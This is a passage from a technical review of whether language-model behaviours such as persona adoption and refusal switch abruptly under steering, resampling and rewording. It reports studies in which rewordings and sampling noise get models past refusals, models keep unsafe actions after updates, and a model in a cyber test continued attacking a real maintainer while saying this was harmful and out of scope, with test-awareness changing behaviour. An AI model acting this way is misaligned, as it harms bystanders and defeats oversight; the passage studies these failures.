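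The second term is the evidence from the examples. Bigelow and colleagues assume that a hypothesis loses a fixed amount of log-probability for each answer it predicts incorrectly. The persona hypothesis predicts all N answers correctly and the alternative predicts none, so the evidence should grow in proportion to N. In practice, language models gain less from each further example. If the nth example adds An^(−α), where α is between 0 and 1, then N examples add about AN^(1−α)/(1−α), or γN^(1−α) with γ = A/(1−α).

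For steering, they assume that the internal state is a sum of nearly perpendicular directions, one per concept, and that the log-odds rise in proportion to how much of the persona's direction the state contains. Adding the steering vector with strength m then adds am to the log-odds, where a measures how strongly the model responds. This amount is the same for every prompt, so steering has the same effect as changing the starting odds b. The full formula is

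log-odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

and the probability of the persona's answer is 1/(1 + exp(−log-odds)). The two answers are equally likely when the log-odds are zero, which happens at

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

A positive crossover N* exists only if am + b is negative. Otherwise the persona's answer is at least as likely as the other one before the model has seen any examples.

### A sharp boundary on a gradual slope

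With the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 0.8 and α = 0.5, the log-odds are m − 4 + 0.8√N. With no steering and no examples, the probability of the persona's answer is 1.8%. The table gives the number of examples needed to reach three higher probabilities.

| Steering strength m | 10% | 50% (the crossover N*) | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12 | 39 | 81 |
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 60 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 42 |

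A chart of N against m, colored by the more likely answer, would have two regions with a clean line between them. Without steering, the line falls between 24 and 26 examples, but the probability rises only from 48% to 52% over that range. Rising from 10% to 90% takes about 55 examples. This increase looks more sudden on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 5 to 60 is about half the distance from 1 to 128.

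Bigelow and colleagues call the two regions phases and the line a phase boundary. They warn that "sudden and dramatic behavioral shifts" can follow slight changes in the settings. The formula allows very steep curves, because a large a makes the probability change quickly with steering. However, it gives exactly one probability for each pair of m and N, so it contains no second stable state and no hysteresis. The phase boundary can therefore be predictable without being a bifurcation. It is also not a true phase transition in the physical sense. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) explains that such a transition is strictly defined only in the limit of a very large system. Finite systems usually respond smoothly.

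### How well the formula predicts real models

Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, at each of 29 steering strengths. For each of the 725 combinations, they drew 100 random sequences of examples and averaged the model's probabilities. They then fitted a, b, γ and α to these averages, separately for each model and dataset. To test the formula's predictions, they left out two or three neighboring steering strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the averages for the missing strengths.

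In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between predicted and measured values, averaged over the five personas, was 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.97 for the crossover N*. The correlations were 0.98 for the probabilities and 0.91 for the crossovers in Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both in Gemma-2-9B. The formula also worked for Llama-3.1-70B (correlation 0.98), which matched the personas after only a few examples.

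Another task had three possible answers and required the model to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. The correlation was 0.96 for this task and 0.87 for a further set of personas with attitudes the model was already likely to express.

These predictions are good but limited, because most of the missing steering strengths lay between strengths used in the fit, and the formula had already been fitted to data from the same persona and model. To predict where a new behavior will switch, someone would first have to run part of the sweep. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, had earlier used a related formula to predict when examples in a prompt would bring back a behavior that fine-tuning had suppressed. That is closer to the safety problem, although it also relies on a fitted curve.

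A high correlation is also weak evidence about steepness. Many of the 725 averages lie near 0 or 1, so a formula that puts the boundary in the right place but makes it somewhat too gradual can still correlate highly with the data.

Averaging can also hide abrupt switches. Suppose the probability jumps at the 10th example in one sequence, the 20th in another and the 40th in a third. The average over 100 such sequences would still rise gradually. Bigelow and colleagues note that their formula fits averages better than the raw data. The smooth curves are therefore good evidence about typical behavior, but a single prompt may switch much more abruptly. Even for a single prompt, though, a dense model's probabilities must change continuously with steering strength.

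The Yes/No format also makes the problem easier than refusal, because the model only has to agree or disagree with a statement, whereas a response to a request can be partial or evasive. Agreeing with a ruthless statement is different from helping with a dangerous task.

### Where steering stops working

The log-odds changed linearly with steering strength only over a limited range, which in Llama-3.1-8B was roughly −3 to 3 for the three dark personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the other two. At much larger strengths, the probability of the persona's answer drifted to 50%, even after many examples.

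Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, provide a likely explanation. Before a model computes its scores, it rescales the internal state to a standard length. If the steering vector is large enough, it makes up almost all of the rescaled state. They proved that the scores then approach fixed values that don't depend on the prompt. A model that gives the same mixture of Yes and No to every statement will match the persona half the time, because the persona answers Yes to half of the statements. An experimenter who sees only the average could mistake this for a return to balanced behavior.

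In some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the persona nonlinearly or not at all, or that their method may have produced a poor vector. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the failures of steering vectors as a sign of where it is wrong to assume that each concept has one straight direction. The formula depends on that assumption, so it doesn't apply to models that don't respond to steering, though they may still have switch points that this kind of steering can't reach.

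Taimeskhanov and colleagues also measured steering curves directly, on eleven models and twelve concepts, including joy, evil and flattery. At each strength, they sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts and had another model judge whether the concept was present. The share of responses with the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve. The exceptions occurred where steering made punctuation the most likely output and the text became incoherent.

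As the steering strength increased, however, the probability of most individual tokens related to the concept rose to a peak and then fell, while a few became steadily more likely and came to dominate. A sweep that tracks only the word "joyful" could therefore show a behavior switching on and then off, even though the concept as a whole keeps becoming more common. This is a reason for refusal experiments to track the total probability of refusing rather than the probability of one typical phrase.

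### Tipping points in GPT-2

In *CBMAS*, Ismail, Kuang and colleagues (2026) varied steering strength in small steps in GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model from 2019. Each prompt contained a user's message and two possible replies. In the main example, reply A was reassuring and reply B was not. The prompt ended with "I choose (", and the order parameter was the score of A minus the score of B. The steering vector was the average difference between the model's internal states when the prompt continued with A and when it continued with B.

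They added the vector at one layer and calculated the two scores from the internal state at later layers. When they added it at the earliest layer and read the scores one layer later, the difference between the scores rose steeply with steering strength and crossed zero. By the last layer, the slope was shallow. In another test, they added the vector at layer 3 and read the scores at layer 6. The difference again rose with steering strength, but it stayed flat when they used a random vector or one perpendicular to the steering vector.

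The flat lines are evidence that the effect depends on the steering vector's direction. In Jones's feedback loop, by contrast, random vectors caused at least as much chaos as a meaningful one. The reassuring reply is always A in the datasets, though, so the vector may encode the letter A as well as reassurance. Swapping the letters in half of the prompts would separate the two, which the random and perpendicular controls cannot do.

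Ismail and colleagues call the point where the preference flips a tipping point. In these sweeps it is a zero crossing, which any continuous line from negative to positive has, however gentle its slope. The steep crossings appear in scores calculated partway through the network, and the effect had mostly faded by the last layer, so a flip at layer 1 or 6 may not change what the model writes. They measured only the next token, so the sweeps don't show whether a change in preference would last through a longer response.

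### Dose thresholds for arithmetic and language

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) studies longer responses. Liu adds increasing amounts of a single neuron's output direction to the model's internal state. Two of the behaviors are harmless and easy to score. In one, the intervention makes Llama-3.1-8B multiply instead of add when given a problem of the form "a + b =", with numbers for a and b. In the other, Qwen3-4B answers an English question in Chinese.

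To compare doses across models, Liu divides the length of the added vector by the length of the internal state. Call this ratio g. The added vector is usually almost perpendicular to the state, so the two form the short sides of a right triangle. The alignment between the new state and the added direction is then

g/√(1 + g²)

Under the formula, the alignment is 0 with no dose, 0.71 when the two lengths are equal, and close to 1 for a very large dose. The measured alignment matched the formula to two decimal places in six models.

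Both harmless behaviors flipped sharply at an alignment of about 0.3, where the added vector is about a third as long as the state. Refusal changed gradually and only partially, reaching half its effect near 0.45. At much larger doses, the text broke down into repetition or nonsense. In the arithmetic case, this happened near 0.84, where the added vector is about 1.5 times as long as the state.

Liu generated the responses at temperature 0, so at any given dose each prompt either shows the new behavior or does not, and the curve records the share of prompts that have flipped. The curve is sharp when the prompts flip at nearly the same dose and gradual when they flip at different doses, even if each flip is abrupt. The refusal result is therefore good evidence that no single threshold applies to all requests, but it does not show how steeply the probability of refusal changes for any one request.

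Liu also tested ten random neurons from the same layer for each of the two behaviors, with doses on the same scale, and none caused a flip. The model kept adding correctly or writing fluent English. The neurons that did cause flips worked even against the prompt's instructions. Qwen3-4B switched to Chinese even when the prompt told it to answer only in English. Rankings based on gradients mostly missed these neurons.

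Liu did not find a switch of this kind for every behavior. None of the 1,200 neurons tested turned an ordinary answer into JSON, a structured data format. In the same number of trials, Liu found no neuron that reversed the order of a sorted list. The best candidate seemed to reverse two of twelve lists, but these were disrupted answers that resembled reversed ones, since both lists began with their largest number and disturbing many different neurons had the same result.

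A threshold can also depend on how long the experimenter lets the model write. In the arithmetic case, the product never appeared before the eighth generated token at any dose. In the language case, the switch occurred at the first token for alignments of 0.30 or more, but took longer near the threshold. As the alignment fell from 0.28 to 0.20, the number of tokens it took for half of the prompts to switch rose from 1 to 3, 8, 24 and finally 96. Below about 0.18, the switch did not occur. Stopping every response after ten tokens would have made the threshold appear too high.

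Liu takes the growing delay as a sign of a continuous transition without hysteresis. The delay alone is weak evidence for this, because systems also linger just past a fold, as Jones's loop did.

Liu was better at predicting where the text would break down than where a behavior would flip. For 15 new neurons related to refusal, the average error in the predicted breakdown point was 0.14 on the alignment scale. Liu also predicted whether each neuron could change the behavior before the text broke down, and was right for 11 of the 15, but always guessing yes would have been right for 10.

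Responses to small doses did not help either. In Qwen2.5-3B, their average strength was 0.16 for neurons known to control refusal and 0.13 for random neurons in the same layers. This result is discouraging for attempts to detect a switch point using small doses below it, although Liu tested only a few ways of measuring the response.

The size of the steering vectors limits what we can learn about ordinary prompts from such thresholds. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) compared steering vectors with the typical change in a model's internal state when scrambled examples in a prompt were replaced with correct ones. Effective vectors were 77 times as long as this change when Qwen put verbs into the past tense, and 26 times as long when Llama translated English into Spanish. Vectors of the same length as the change had little effect.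 A sweep of steering strength can therefore cross a threshold at internal states that no ordinary prompt produces.

### Basins between layers

Sharp flips may occur because the layers pull nearby internal states together. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested this by moving an internal state along a circle, which keeps its length constant, and passing each point through several layers. They call a region a *basin* if a small change of angle there barely changed the output. The basins were separated by barriers, where the same change of angle moved the output much more.

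In Llama-3.1-8B, internal states from English, Chinese and Greek text lay in three separate basins. Steering a state from the English basin into the Chinese one changed the most likely next token from English to Chinese. Llama 3 8B Instruct had a similar pair of basins for refusal and compliance. Steering only the first token of a response into the refusal basin made the model refuse to explain why the sky is blue, and later tokens tended to fall in the same basin without further steering.

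They also used the basins to choose the steering strength separately for each token. Compared with the best fixed strength, this reduced the share of tokens that were still not Chinese from 8.2% to 6.6% on web text and from 11.2% to 10.6% on Wikipedia text. The basins contain some information about the right strength, but a well-chosen fixed strength does almost as well.

This picture is hard to reconcile with the linear effect that Bigelow and colleagues found. If the barriers affect the output, the log-odds should stay nearly flat while the state moves within a basin and change quickly as it crosses a barrier. Averaging over 100 sequences might hide these quick changes, because different prompts would reach the barrier at different steering strengths. Measuring the log-odds for individual prompts while varying the steering strength in small increments would help settle whether it does.

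The basins describe how a few layers squeeze and stretch the space of internal states, and a state passes through those layers only once per token, so even clear barriers between basins would not amount to a bifurcation. The refusal that continued after one steered token is more interesting because it lasted through the feedback loop of generation. But the steered token also changed the text that followed, and that text alone could have kept the refusal going.

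### Switching the push off

Of these experiments, Liu's release test comes closest to testing for hysteresis. Liu applied the dose until the behavior flipped, then removed it and let the model continue writing. If the flip had put the model into a second stable state, the new behavior should have continued.

After the release, the arithmetic flip mostly reverted, and 8% to 33% of the prompts still showed multiplication. The language flip persisted in 83% to 100% of the prompts, which on its own looks like strong hysteresis.

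In a control experiment, Liu gave the model the opening of a response in Chinese and let it continue without ever applying a dose. It continued in Chinese for 11 of 12 prompts, compared with none when the opening was in ordinary English. The earlier tokens carried no trace of the intervention except the words themselves, yet the Chinese persisted about as strongly as it did after a release. Liu concludes that the text already generated sustained the behavior, and that the neuron did not hold the model in a bistable internal state.

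With only twelve prompts, the exact rates are uncertain, but the difference between 11 and 0 is too large to be chance. The control also changes what the result means in practice. A user who sees only the conversation would still find that the behavior depends on its history, because removing the original cause does not restore the old behavior. But deleting or replacing the Chinese opening should restore it, whereas a bistable internal state could survive such an edit.

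The model and the text together might still form a system with two stable states, one for each language. A single release can't establish this, because the text stays in the context whether or not the behavior is stable. One test would be to insert an English sentence into the Chinese response and see whether the model returns to Chinese. Another would be to raise and lower the dose slowly within one long response.

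## Repeated sampling and rewording near the refusal boundary

Researchers can also study the refusal boundary without steering, by sending the same request many times or rewording it. Neither method needs access to the model's weights.

### Estimating the probability of refusal

To estimate how likely a model is to refuse a prompt, a researcher sends the prompt n times at a fixed temperature, in a new conversation each time, and counts the refusals. If the true probability is p, the share of refusals has a standard error (its typical distance from p) of

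√(p(1 − p)/n)

The error is largest when the true refusal rate p is 0.5, so estimates are least precise at the refusal boundary. The table shows what to expect at that rate.

| Samples | Standard error | Range containing about 95% of estimates | Chance that all responses agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 20% to 80% | 6% |
| 20 | 11 points | 30% to 70% | 0.0002% |
| 100 | 5 points | 40% to 60% | practically zero |

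A model refuses a prompt that lies exactly on the boundary half the time. With five samples per prompt, about one in sixteen such prompts will give the same result every time and so look stable. Halving the standard error of an estimated refusal rate takes four times as many samples. Comparing two wordings is harder because both estimates contain errors. If a model refuses each wording exactly half the time, estimates from 20 samples each will differ by 30 percentage points or more in about 8% of comparisons.

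A refusal probability that varies smoothly will produce a mixture of refusals and answers to the same prompt when it is near one half, so a mixture is not evidence of a jump. Repeatedly sampling one prompt measures the probability of refusal for that prompt, but not how sharply the probability changes as the wording changes. It also doesn't show where in a response the model settles on refusing, which researchers study by resampling from partial responses.

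### Changing only the seed and the temperature

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests from the public test sets AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model responded to each request 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1). A seed is a number that fixes the random choices during sampling. Claude 3.5 Haiku then labeled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance.

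Larsen's stability index is the share of a prompt's 20 responses that have the most common label. Larsen calls a prompt unstable if the index is below 0.8. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts had responses with at least two different labels, and 7% to 12% were unstable.

A prompt can flip in this sense without being near the boundary. If a model refuses a prompt 95% of the time, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 responses will not be a refusal. The index also depends on the number of responses, so stability scores from different numbers of samples are not comparable. For a prompt that a model refuses half the time and answers half the time, the index averages 0.59 with 20 responses but 0.69 with five.

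The share of prompts with mixed labels across five seeds, averaged over the four models, rose from 7.8% at temperature 0 to 19.4% at temperature 1. The 20 responses to each prompt combine four temperatures, so some of the flips in the pooled results come from the change in temperature rather than from chance at any one setting.

The flips at temperature 0 probably come in part from rounding. At that setting, Qwen 2.5 produced identical text across all five seeds for only 18% of the prompts. The judge also sometimes gave different labels to identical responses, which accounts for at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips at temperature 0.

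Larsen had a second judge label the responses of two of the models. Keeping only the responses on which the judges agreed reduced the share of prompts that flipped from 26.8% to 17.5%. Counting partial help as refusal also reduced the average share across all four models, from 24.9% to 11.4%, so more than half of the prompts that flipped never drew full compliance.

Requests involving copyright looked by far the least stable, with 89% of 112 prompts unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen assigned these categories afterwards by searching the prompts for keywords, and 292 prompts matched none of the specific categories. Keyword errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the groups may differ in length or form, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of subject matter.

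Larsen also found that prompts with higher compliance rates were less stable, and interpreted this as models wavering on borderline requests. Part of the correlation comes from how the stability index is calculated, because when a model refuses most prompts, any occasional compliance lowers the index.

For Llama, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 in 92.5% of cases. Agreement rose to 95% with three responses and 98% with ten. Larsen uses these results to recommend sample sizes, with more samples at higher temperatures. These sample sizes are adequate for guessing which behavior is more common, but measuring a probability near one half takes many more samples.

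Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, took the prompts that each of seven models refused at temperature 0 and sampled ten responses to each at temperature 2. On average, 91.9% of the responses were still coherent refusals. Depending on the model, 14.5% to 38.2% of the prompts drew at least one coherent response that was not a refusal. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of not drawing a coherent refusal on each try, about 57% of prompts would have failed to draw one at least once. The failures are therefore probably concentrated in a minority of prompts, although some of the gap may come from incoherent responses, which are included in the 8.1% but not in the 14.5% to 38.2%.

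Their remedy first generates the beginning of a response at temperature 0. If it looks like a refusal, the system completes and returns it. Otherwise, the system discards it and samples normally. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3%. The remedy also creates a real discontinuity in the system. Where the temperature-0 response changes from a refusal to an answer, the probability of refusal drops at once from nearly 100% to its value under ordinary sampling.

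### Twenty-five rewordings of each request

Heverin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Evaluations*, varied the wording instead. He started with 66 harmful requests that GPT-4.1 refused and 65 that GPT-4o refused, and wrote 25 variations of each. The variations assigned the model a role, changed the scope of the request, added constraints, made the request hypothetical or made it more abstract. He removed one blank output and labeled the remaining 3,274 responses by hand as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

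GPT-4o refused 95.6% of the variations and GPT-4.1 refused 94.7%, but 28% of the original requests to GPT-4o and 32% of those to GPT-4.1 had at least one variation that drew partial or full compliance. If compliance had been equally likely for every request, these shares would have been about 67% and 74%, so some requests were much closer to the boundary than others.

Heverin measures the variability of the outcomes with Shannon entropy:

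H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of responses with label i. The entropy is 0 if all responses have the same label, 1 bit if they are split evenly between two labels, and 1.58 bits if they are split evenly among all three. Over all responses, it was 0.29 bits for GPT-4o and 0.35 for GPT-4.1. For most individual requests it was 0. A single compliance among 25 responses gives 0.24 bits, so this measure, like Larsen's flip rate, responds strongly to rare events.

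Heverin also fitted logistic regressions, in which the type of content requested predicted compliance much more strongly than the style of rewording. GPT-4o complied at least partly with 16% of the variations that asked for ransomware messages, and GPT-4.1 with 24%, but neither complied with any that asked for malware code. The effect of content type remained after he accounted for the tendency of variations of the same request to have similar outcomes. As in Larsen's work, the content types were based on keywords.

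The main weakness is that each variation got only one response. Suppose that a researcher samples n responses to each of several wordings. The variance of the observed refusal rates is then, on average,

variance of the true probabilities + average of p(1 − p)/n

The first term is the effect of wording and the second is chance. With many samples per wording, the second term becomes small and what remains is due to wording. With n = 1, the two terms always add up to m(1 − m), where m is the average probability, whether or not the probability differs between wordings. Five compliant responses to 25 variations could therefore mean that every variation has a 20% chance of working, or that five always work and the rest never do. Zhou and colleagues avoided this problem by also sending the original wording repeatedly.

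Some variations also changed the request itself. Asking for a high-level description is milder than asking for a finished product, so a model may reasonably respond differently to the two. This matters most for partial compliance, which made up 22% of compliant responses from GPT-4o and 32% of those from GPT-4.1.

### The same intent with more detail

Rewording a request can also affect whether the model understands it. A model that refuses a vague request but helps with a detailed one may be applying the same policy to both, but have recognized the harmful purpose in only one. *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate differences in recognition from differences in policy.

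They wrote 120 harmful intents, each in four versions: vague or detailed, with or without an explicit cue that the request was risky. The action, its object and its goal stayed the same across versions, while the context and format could change. All the prompts were abstract and contained no usable instructions. The main comparison is between the vague and detailed versions without the cue. Because both express the same intent, differences between topics cannot explain the result.

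Each of the 25 models received every prompt twice, once to identify the action, object, goal, context and format of the request, and once to respond as an ordinary assistant. Wang and colleagues scored the first run from 0 to 4, where 3 meant the model had identified at least the action, object and goal. They kept a pair only if the model scored 3 or more on both versions, which left 2,335 of the 3,000 pairs.

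Among these pairs, the detailed version lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 31. In 451 pairs, the model refused the vague version but not the detailed one. The net change implies that the reverse happened in only about 40 pairs. Harmful cooperation rose by 10.7 points, although this estimate was less certain. The explicit risk cue had no clear effect on its own.

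The filter makes it unlikely that the main result arose because the model failed to recognize the general purpose of one version. But the model identified the purpose in a separate run, so it may not have used that understanding when it responded. It may also have understood the two versions differently in subtler ways. When Wang and colleagues required a perfect score on both versions, only 766 pairs remained, the fall in refusals shrank to 6.4 points, and the result was no longer statistically conclusive.

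The labels also add uncertainty. Models assigned them, and in a check of 400 records weighted toward difficult cases, the refusal label matched the human consensus 77% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also examined the text of the pairs that went from refusal to non-refusal. Refusal language fell almost to zero and the responses became more task-oriented, which they take as a sign of a distinct shift in response mode. This is weak evidence for an abrupt change because they had selected the pairs for losing the refusal. The second response would contain almost no refusal language even if the underlying probability of refusal had changed gradually.

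All the responses were generated at temperature 0, so the flips don't show how much the probability of refusal changed. Even if repeated sampling showed a large difference between two versions, it would not locate a threshold between them, because the probability could fall in one step or decline evenly.

To find out, someone would have to write intermediate versions of each request and sample each version many times. Ten versions with 100 samples each would take 1,000 responses per request, and estimated refusal rates near 50% would still be uncertain by about 10 percentage points in either direction. Grid maps of prompts already include some of these intermediate versions.

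A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to this. They added different kinds of detail, separately and in combination, to 60 intents and tested six models. On a safety scale from 0 to 4, adding constraints alone lowered the average score by 0.71, about as much as adding all the details (0.69). Adding details about the object alone lowered it by 0.48. Because the score did not fall steadily as details were added, the number of details is a poor control parameter. A useful path between two prompts would have to vary one kind of detail gradually. The averages also do not show where any single request crosses the refusal boundary.

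### Behavior that does not switch when it should

A model can also fail by doing the same thing after the facts have changed. *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks* (Choi and Kwon, 2026) tested this with 351 multiple-choice scenarios from PacifAIst, a benchmark on conflicts between an AI system's goals and human safety. Each scenario had an original version and a version with an update that made the previously safe action harmful. For example, letting a robot arm continue is no longer the cautious choice if it starts to endanger a worker.

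The main measure is the share of initially correct cases in which a model still chose the original action after the update. Across 12 models, this share averaged 32.4% on safety cases, compared with 15.1% on similar changes to ordinary commonsense questions. The safety figure ranged from 16% for Qwen3-32B to 78% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Models that performed well on the original scenarios did not always adapt to the update. In scenarios about dividing limited resources, every model chose correctly more than 90% of the time before the update, but afterward they kept the old action in 14% to 90% of cases, depending on the model.

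Misunderstanding explains only some of these failures. Choi and Kwon asked three of the models to predict the consequences of the original action. The models correctly predicted the harm in 271 of the 320 cases where they had failed to switch.

The results also depended on whether the instructions described the update as verified. In a subset of seven models, the old action was kept 25.0% of the time on average. This rate fell to 22.5% when the instructions described the update as verified and rose to 44.4% when they described it as unverified. Gemini-3.1-Pro's rate rose from 17% to 78% in the unverified condition. Some of this persistence may be reasonable caution about an unsupported claim. In a separate set of 24 scenarios that presented the updates as readings from monitors or sensors, models rarely kept the old action.

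The update's credibility would make a good control parameter. A researcher could state that the update has a 10%, 20% or 90% chance of being correct and estimate the probability of switching at each level. Choi and Kwon tested only a few descriptions and mostly used temperature 0, so their results don't show how abruptly any model responds to credibility.

The original and updated scenarios were separate prompts, so this persistence is not hysteresis. The results are consistent with a single switch point that lies further along than it should.

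### Replays with added clarifications

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied the evidence in smaller steps after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity test with internet access, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 acted against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

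In the most serious run, Mythos 5 targeted a software maintainer whom it described as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this run from just before a key action, starting from a summary of the model's earlier work. Software uses such summaries to keep long tasks within a model's context limit. They added 0 to 16 clarifications to the summary, in steps of two, which stated or suggested that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was using the real internet.

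For each number of clarifications, they ran 25 continuations with simulated tool results and no internet access. They also asked the model directly whether continuing would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5's output began to describe the attack as harmful and out of scope more often than not, but the attack rate did not fall. The model continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 clarifications.

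Changing the same control parameter therefore switched the model's stated judgment but not its behavior. Researchers can't assume that a switch point in answers to questions about an action is also a switch point for the action. The size of this discrepancy also depends on the question. Six of seven models often continued despite saying that continuing would harm a real person. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear discrepancy.

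The flat attack rate does not show how far Mythos 5 was from switching. A result of 25 out of 25 is compatible with a true rate as low as 86%. The clarifications could also have changed the underlying log-odds substantially without visibly changing the attack rate. If the log-odds of continuing fell from 10 to 4, the probability would fall only from 99.995% to 98.2%.

The point at four clarifications is also not a precise threshold. Järviniemi and colleagues averaged over random selections of clarifications, some of which may have been much more persuasive than others. Such an average can hide abrupt switches.

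As the task went on, Mythos 5 also became more likely to say that the maintainer was simulated, although the evidence did not support that claim. Järviniemi and colleagues measured this by asking the model after every turn in the runs with 16 clarifications. The text already in the model's context may have sustained the mistake, as earlier text sustained the Chinese responses in Liu's release test.

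An explicit instruction had a much larger effect than the clarifications. When the summary also contained a section telling the model not to attack, the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs. An instruction is a different kind of input from another piece of evidence, so this result does not show that a threshold lies just beyond 16 clarifications. One could look for a threshold by varying the strength of the instruction, from a mild statement about scope to a direct prohibition.

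One newer model, Opus 5.5, never continued the attack in these replays. Its reasoning also showed more awareness that it might be in an alignment test, and such awareness generally led models not to attack. Its behavior may therefore depend on how much the situation resembles a test, a second control parameter that the clarifications did not vary independently.

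## Maps of sensitivity inside models and across prompts

A sensitivity map covers many points at once, while sampling and rewording test a model one prompt at a time. If switch points stood out on such a map, researchers could find them without crossing each one.

### A bound from the gradient

The local sensitivity of a function of one variable is its derivative, the change in output per unit of input when the change is very small. A model's internal state has thousands of coordinates, and the output has a derivative with respect to each one. These derivatives form the *gradient*, a vector whose length (its norm) is the output's fastest rate of change in any direction.

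Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, applied this to prompts that have the same meaning but different wording. Let h₀ and h₁ be the internal states that two wordings produce at some layer, and let π(y|h) be the probability of a particular next token y. If the two states are close together, then

log π(y|h₁) − log π(y|h₀) ≈ ∇log π(y|h₀) · (h₁ − h₀)

The size of a dot product is never greater than the product of the two vectors' lengths, which gives the bound

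|change in log-probability| ≤ gradient norm × distance between the states

For example, with a gradient norm of 0.02 and a distance of 70, the log-probability can change by up to 1.4, enough to multiply or divide the probability by about 4.

Liu and Chu combined 12 prompt templates with 500 examples from each of five datasets, mostly multiple-choice questions, and tested eleven models with up to 4 billion parameters. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between the internal states for two wordings grew from almost 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but the product of the distance and the gradient still grew. Typing errors moved the internal state more than formatting errors did, and paraphrases moved it least. Within each model family, models with a larger average bound were also more sensitive on an existing measure, although each family had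 only two or three sizes.

The inequality holds for the linear approximation but not necessarily for the model, because Liu and Chu drop the remaining terms. They justify this by arguing that prompts with the same meaning have nearby states, yet their main finding is that the layers move these states apart. A true bound would use the largest gradient on the straight line between the two states, and finding that gradient requires a sweep along the line.

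A large bound also doesn't imply a large change. The first-order change equals the bound only if the state moves exactly along the gradient. In 3,000 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so the first-order change is typically about 2% of the bound. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) similarly points out that two rewrites of a real prompt can both move the internal state a long way while only one changes the answer.

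### Small gradients before a steep change

On the logistic curve, where p is the probability of refusal and u the distance from the refusal boundary, the slope is

dp/du = kp(1 − p)

The slope is largest at the boundary, where it equals k/4, and almost zero wherever the model nearly always refuses or nearly always answers. The table uses k = 100. Its last column shows the refusal rate predicted at the boundary by extending the slope in a straight line. The true rate there is always 50%.

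| Distance from the boundary | Probability of refusal | Slope | Predicted refusal at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 99.995% | 0.0045 | 99.95% |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.66 | 96.0% |
| 0.02 | 88.1% | 10.5 | 67.1% |

At a distance of 0.10, refusals fall about 1,100 times as much as predicted. A map of probability gradients would therefore mark this prompt as one of the safest.

The choice of order parameter is part of the problem. The log-odds of refusal are ku, so their slope is k at every distance, and a linear extrapolation from any point reaches zero exactly at the boundary. The log-probability of the less likely outcome also works well, because its slope is close to k in size when that outcome is rare. The log-probability of the more likely outcome has a slope of k(1 − p), which again approaches zero as that outcome becomes certain. Liu and Chu mostly tracked the correct answer, so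 their gradients are small wherever the model is already confident and right. The log-probability of complying is a better measure of whether a refusing model is close to complying.

This remedy assumes that the log-odds change in proportion to the distance. If they are flat near a prompt and steep further away, their gradient at the prompt is also misleading.

### Flat regions and sharp borders

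Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues found this kind of shape inside several models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024). They took the internal states A and B that two prompts produced at the last token after the first layer. They replaced A with the mixture A + α(B − A) at 50 values of α from 0 to 1, ran the remaining layers each time, and measured how far the final state had moved.

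When the last word of "The house at the end of the street was very" changed to "in", the final state of a small Qwen2 model barely moved at first, then changed sharply, and then barely moved again. When the last word of a sentence about a dusty book changed from "mist" to "dust", the final state moved at a nearly constant rate. Janiak and colleagues interpret the first pattern as a border between two *stable regions* and the second as movement within one region.

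They then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books. In models with random weights, the typical curve was almost a straight line. It steepened during training and was steeper in larger models. The typical maximum slope of the individual curves also rose, so the trend did not come only from borders lining up at the same α. Backour's later experiments with blended words show the same effects of training and size.

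The evidence for a link to meaning was weaker. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs shrank in larger Qwen2 models, and Janiak and colleagues reported that Gemma, Google's open model family, was an exception to the general pattern.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) later revised this exception in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, finding flat regions in six models, including Gemma-2-9B. They rotated the internal state at constant length instead of moving it along a straight line, as the earlier work had, and recorded the angle at which a later layer's state had changed by a set amount.

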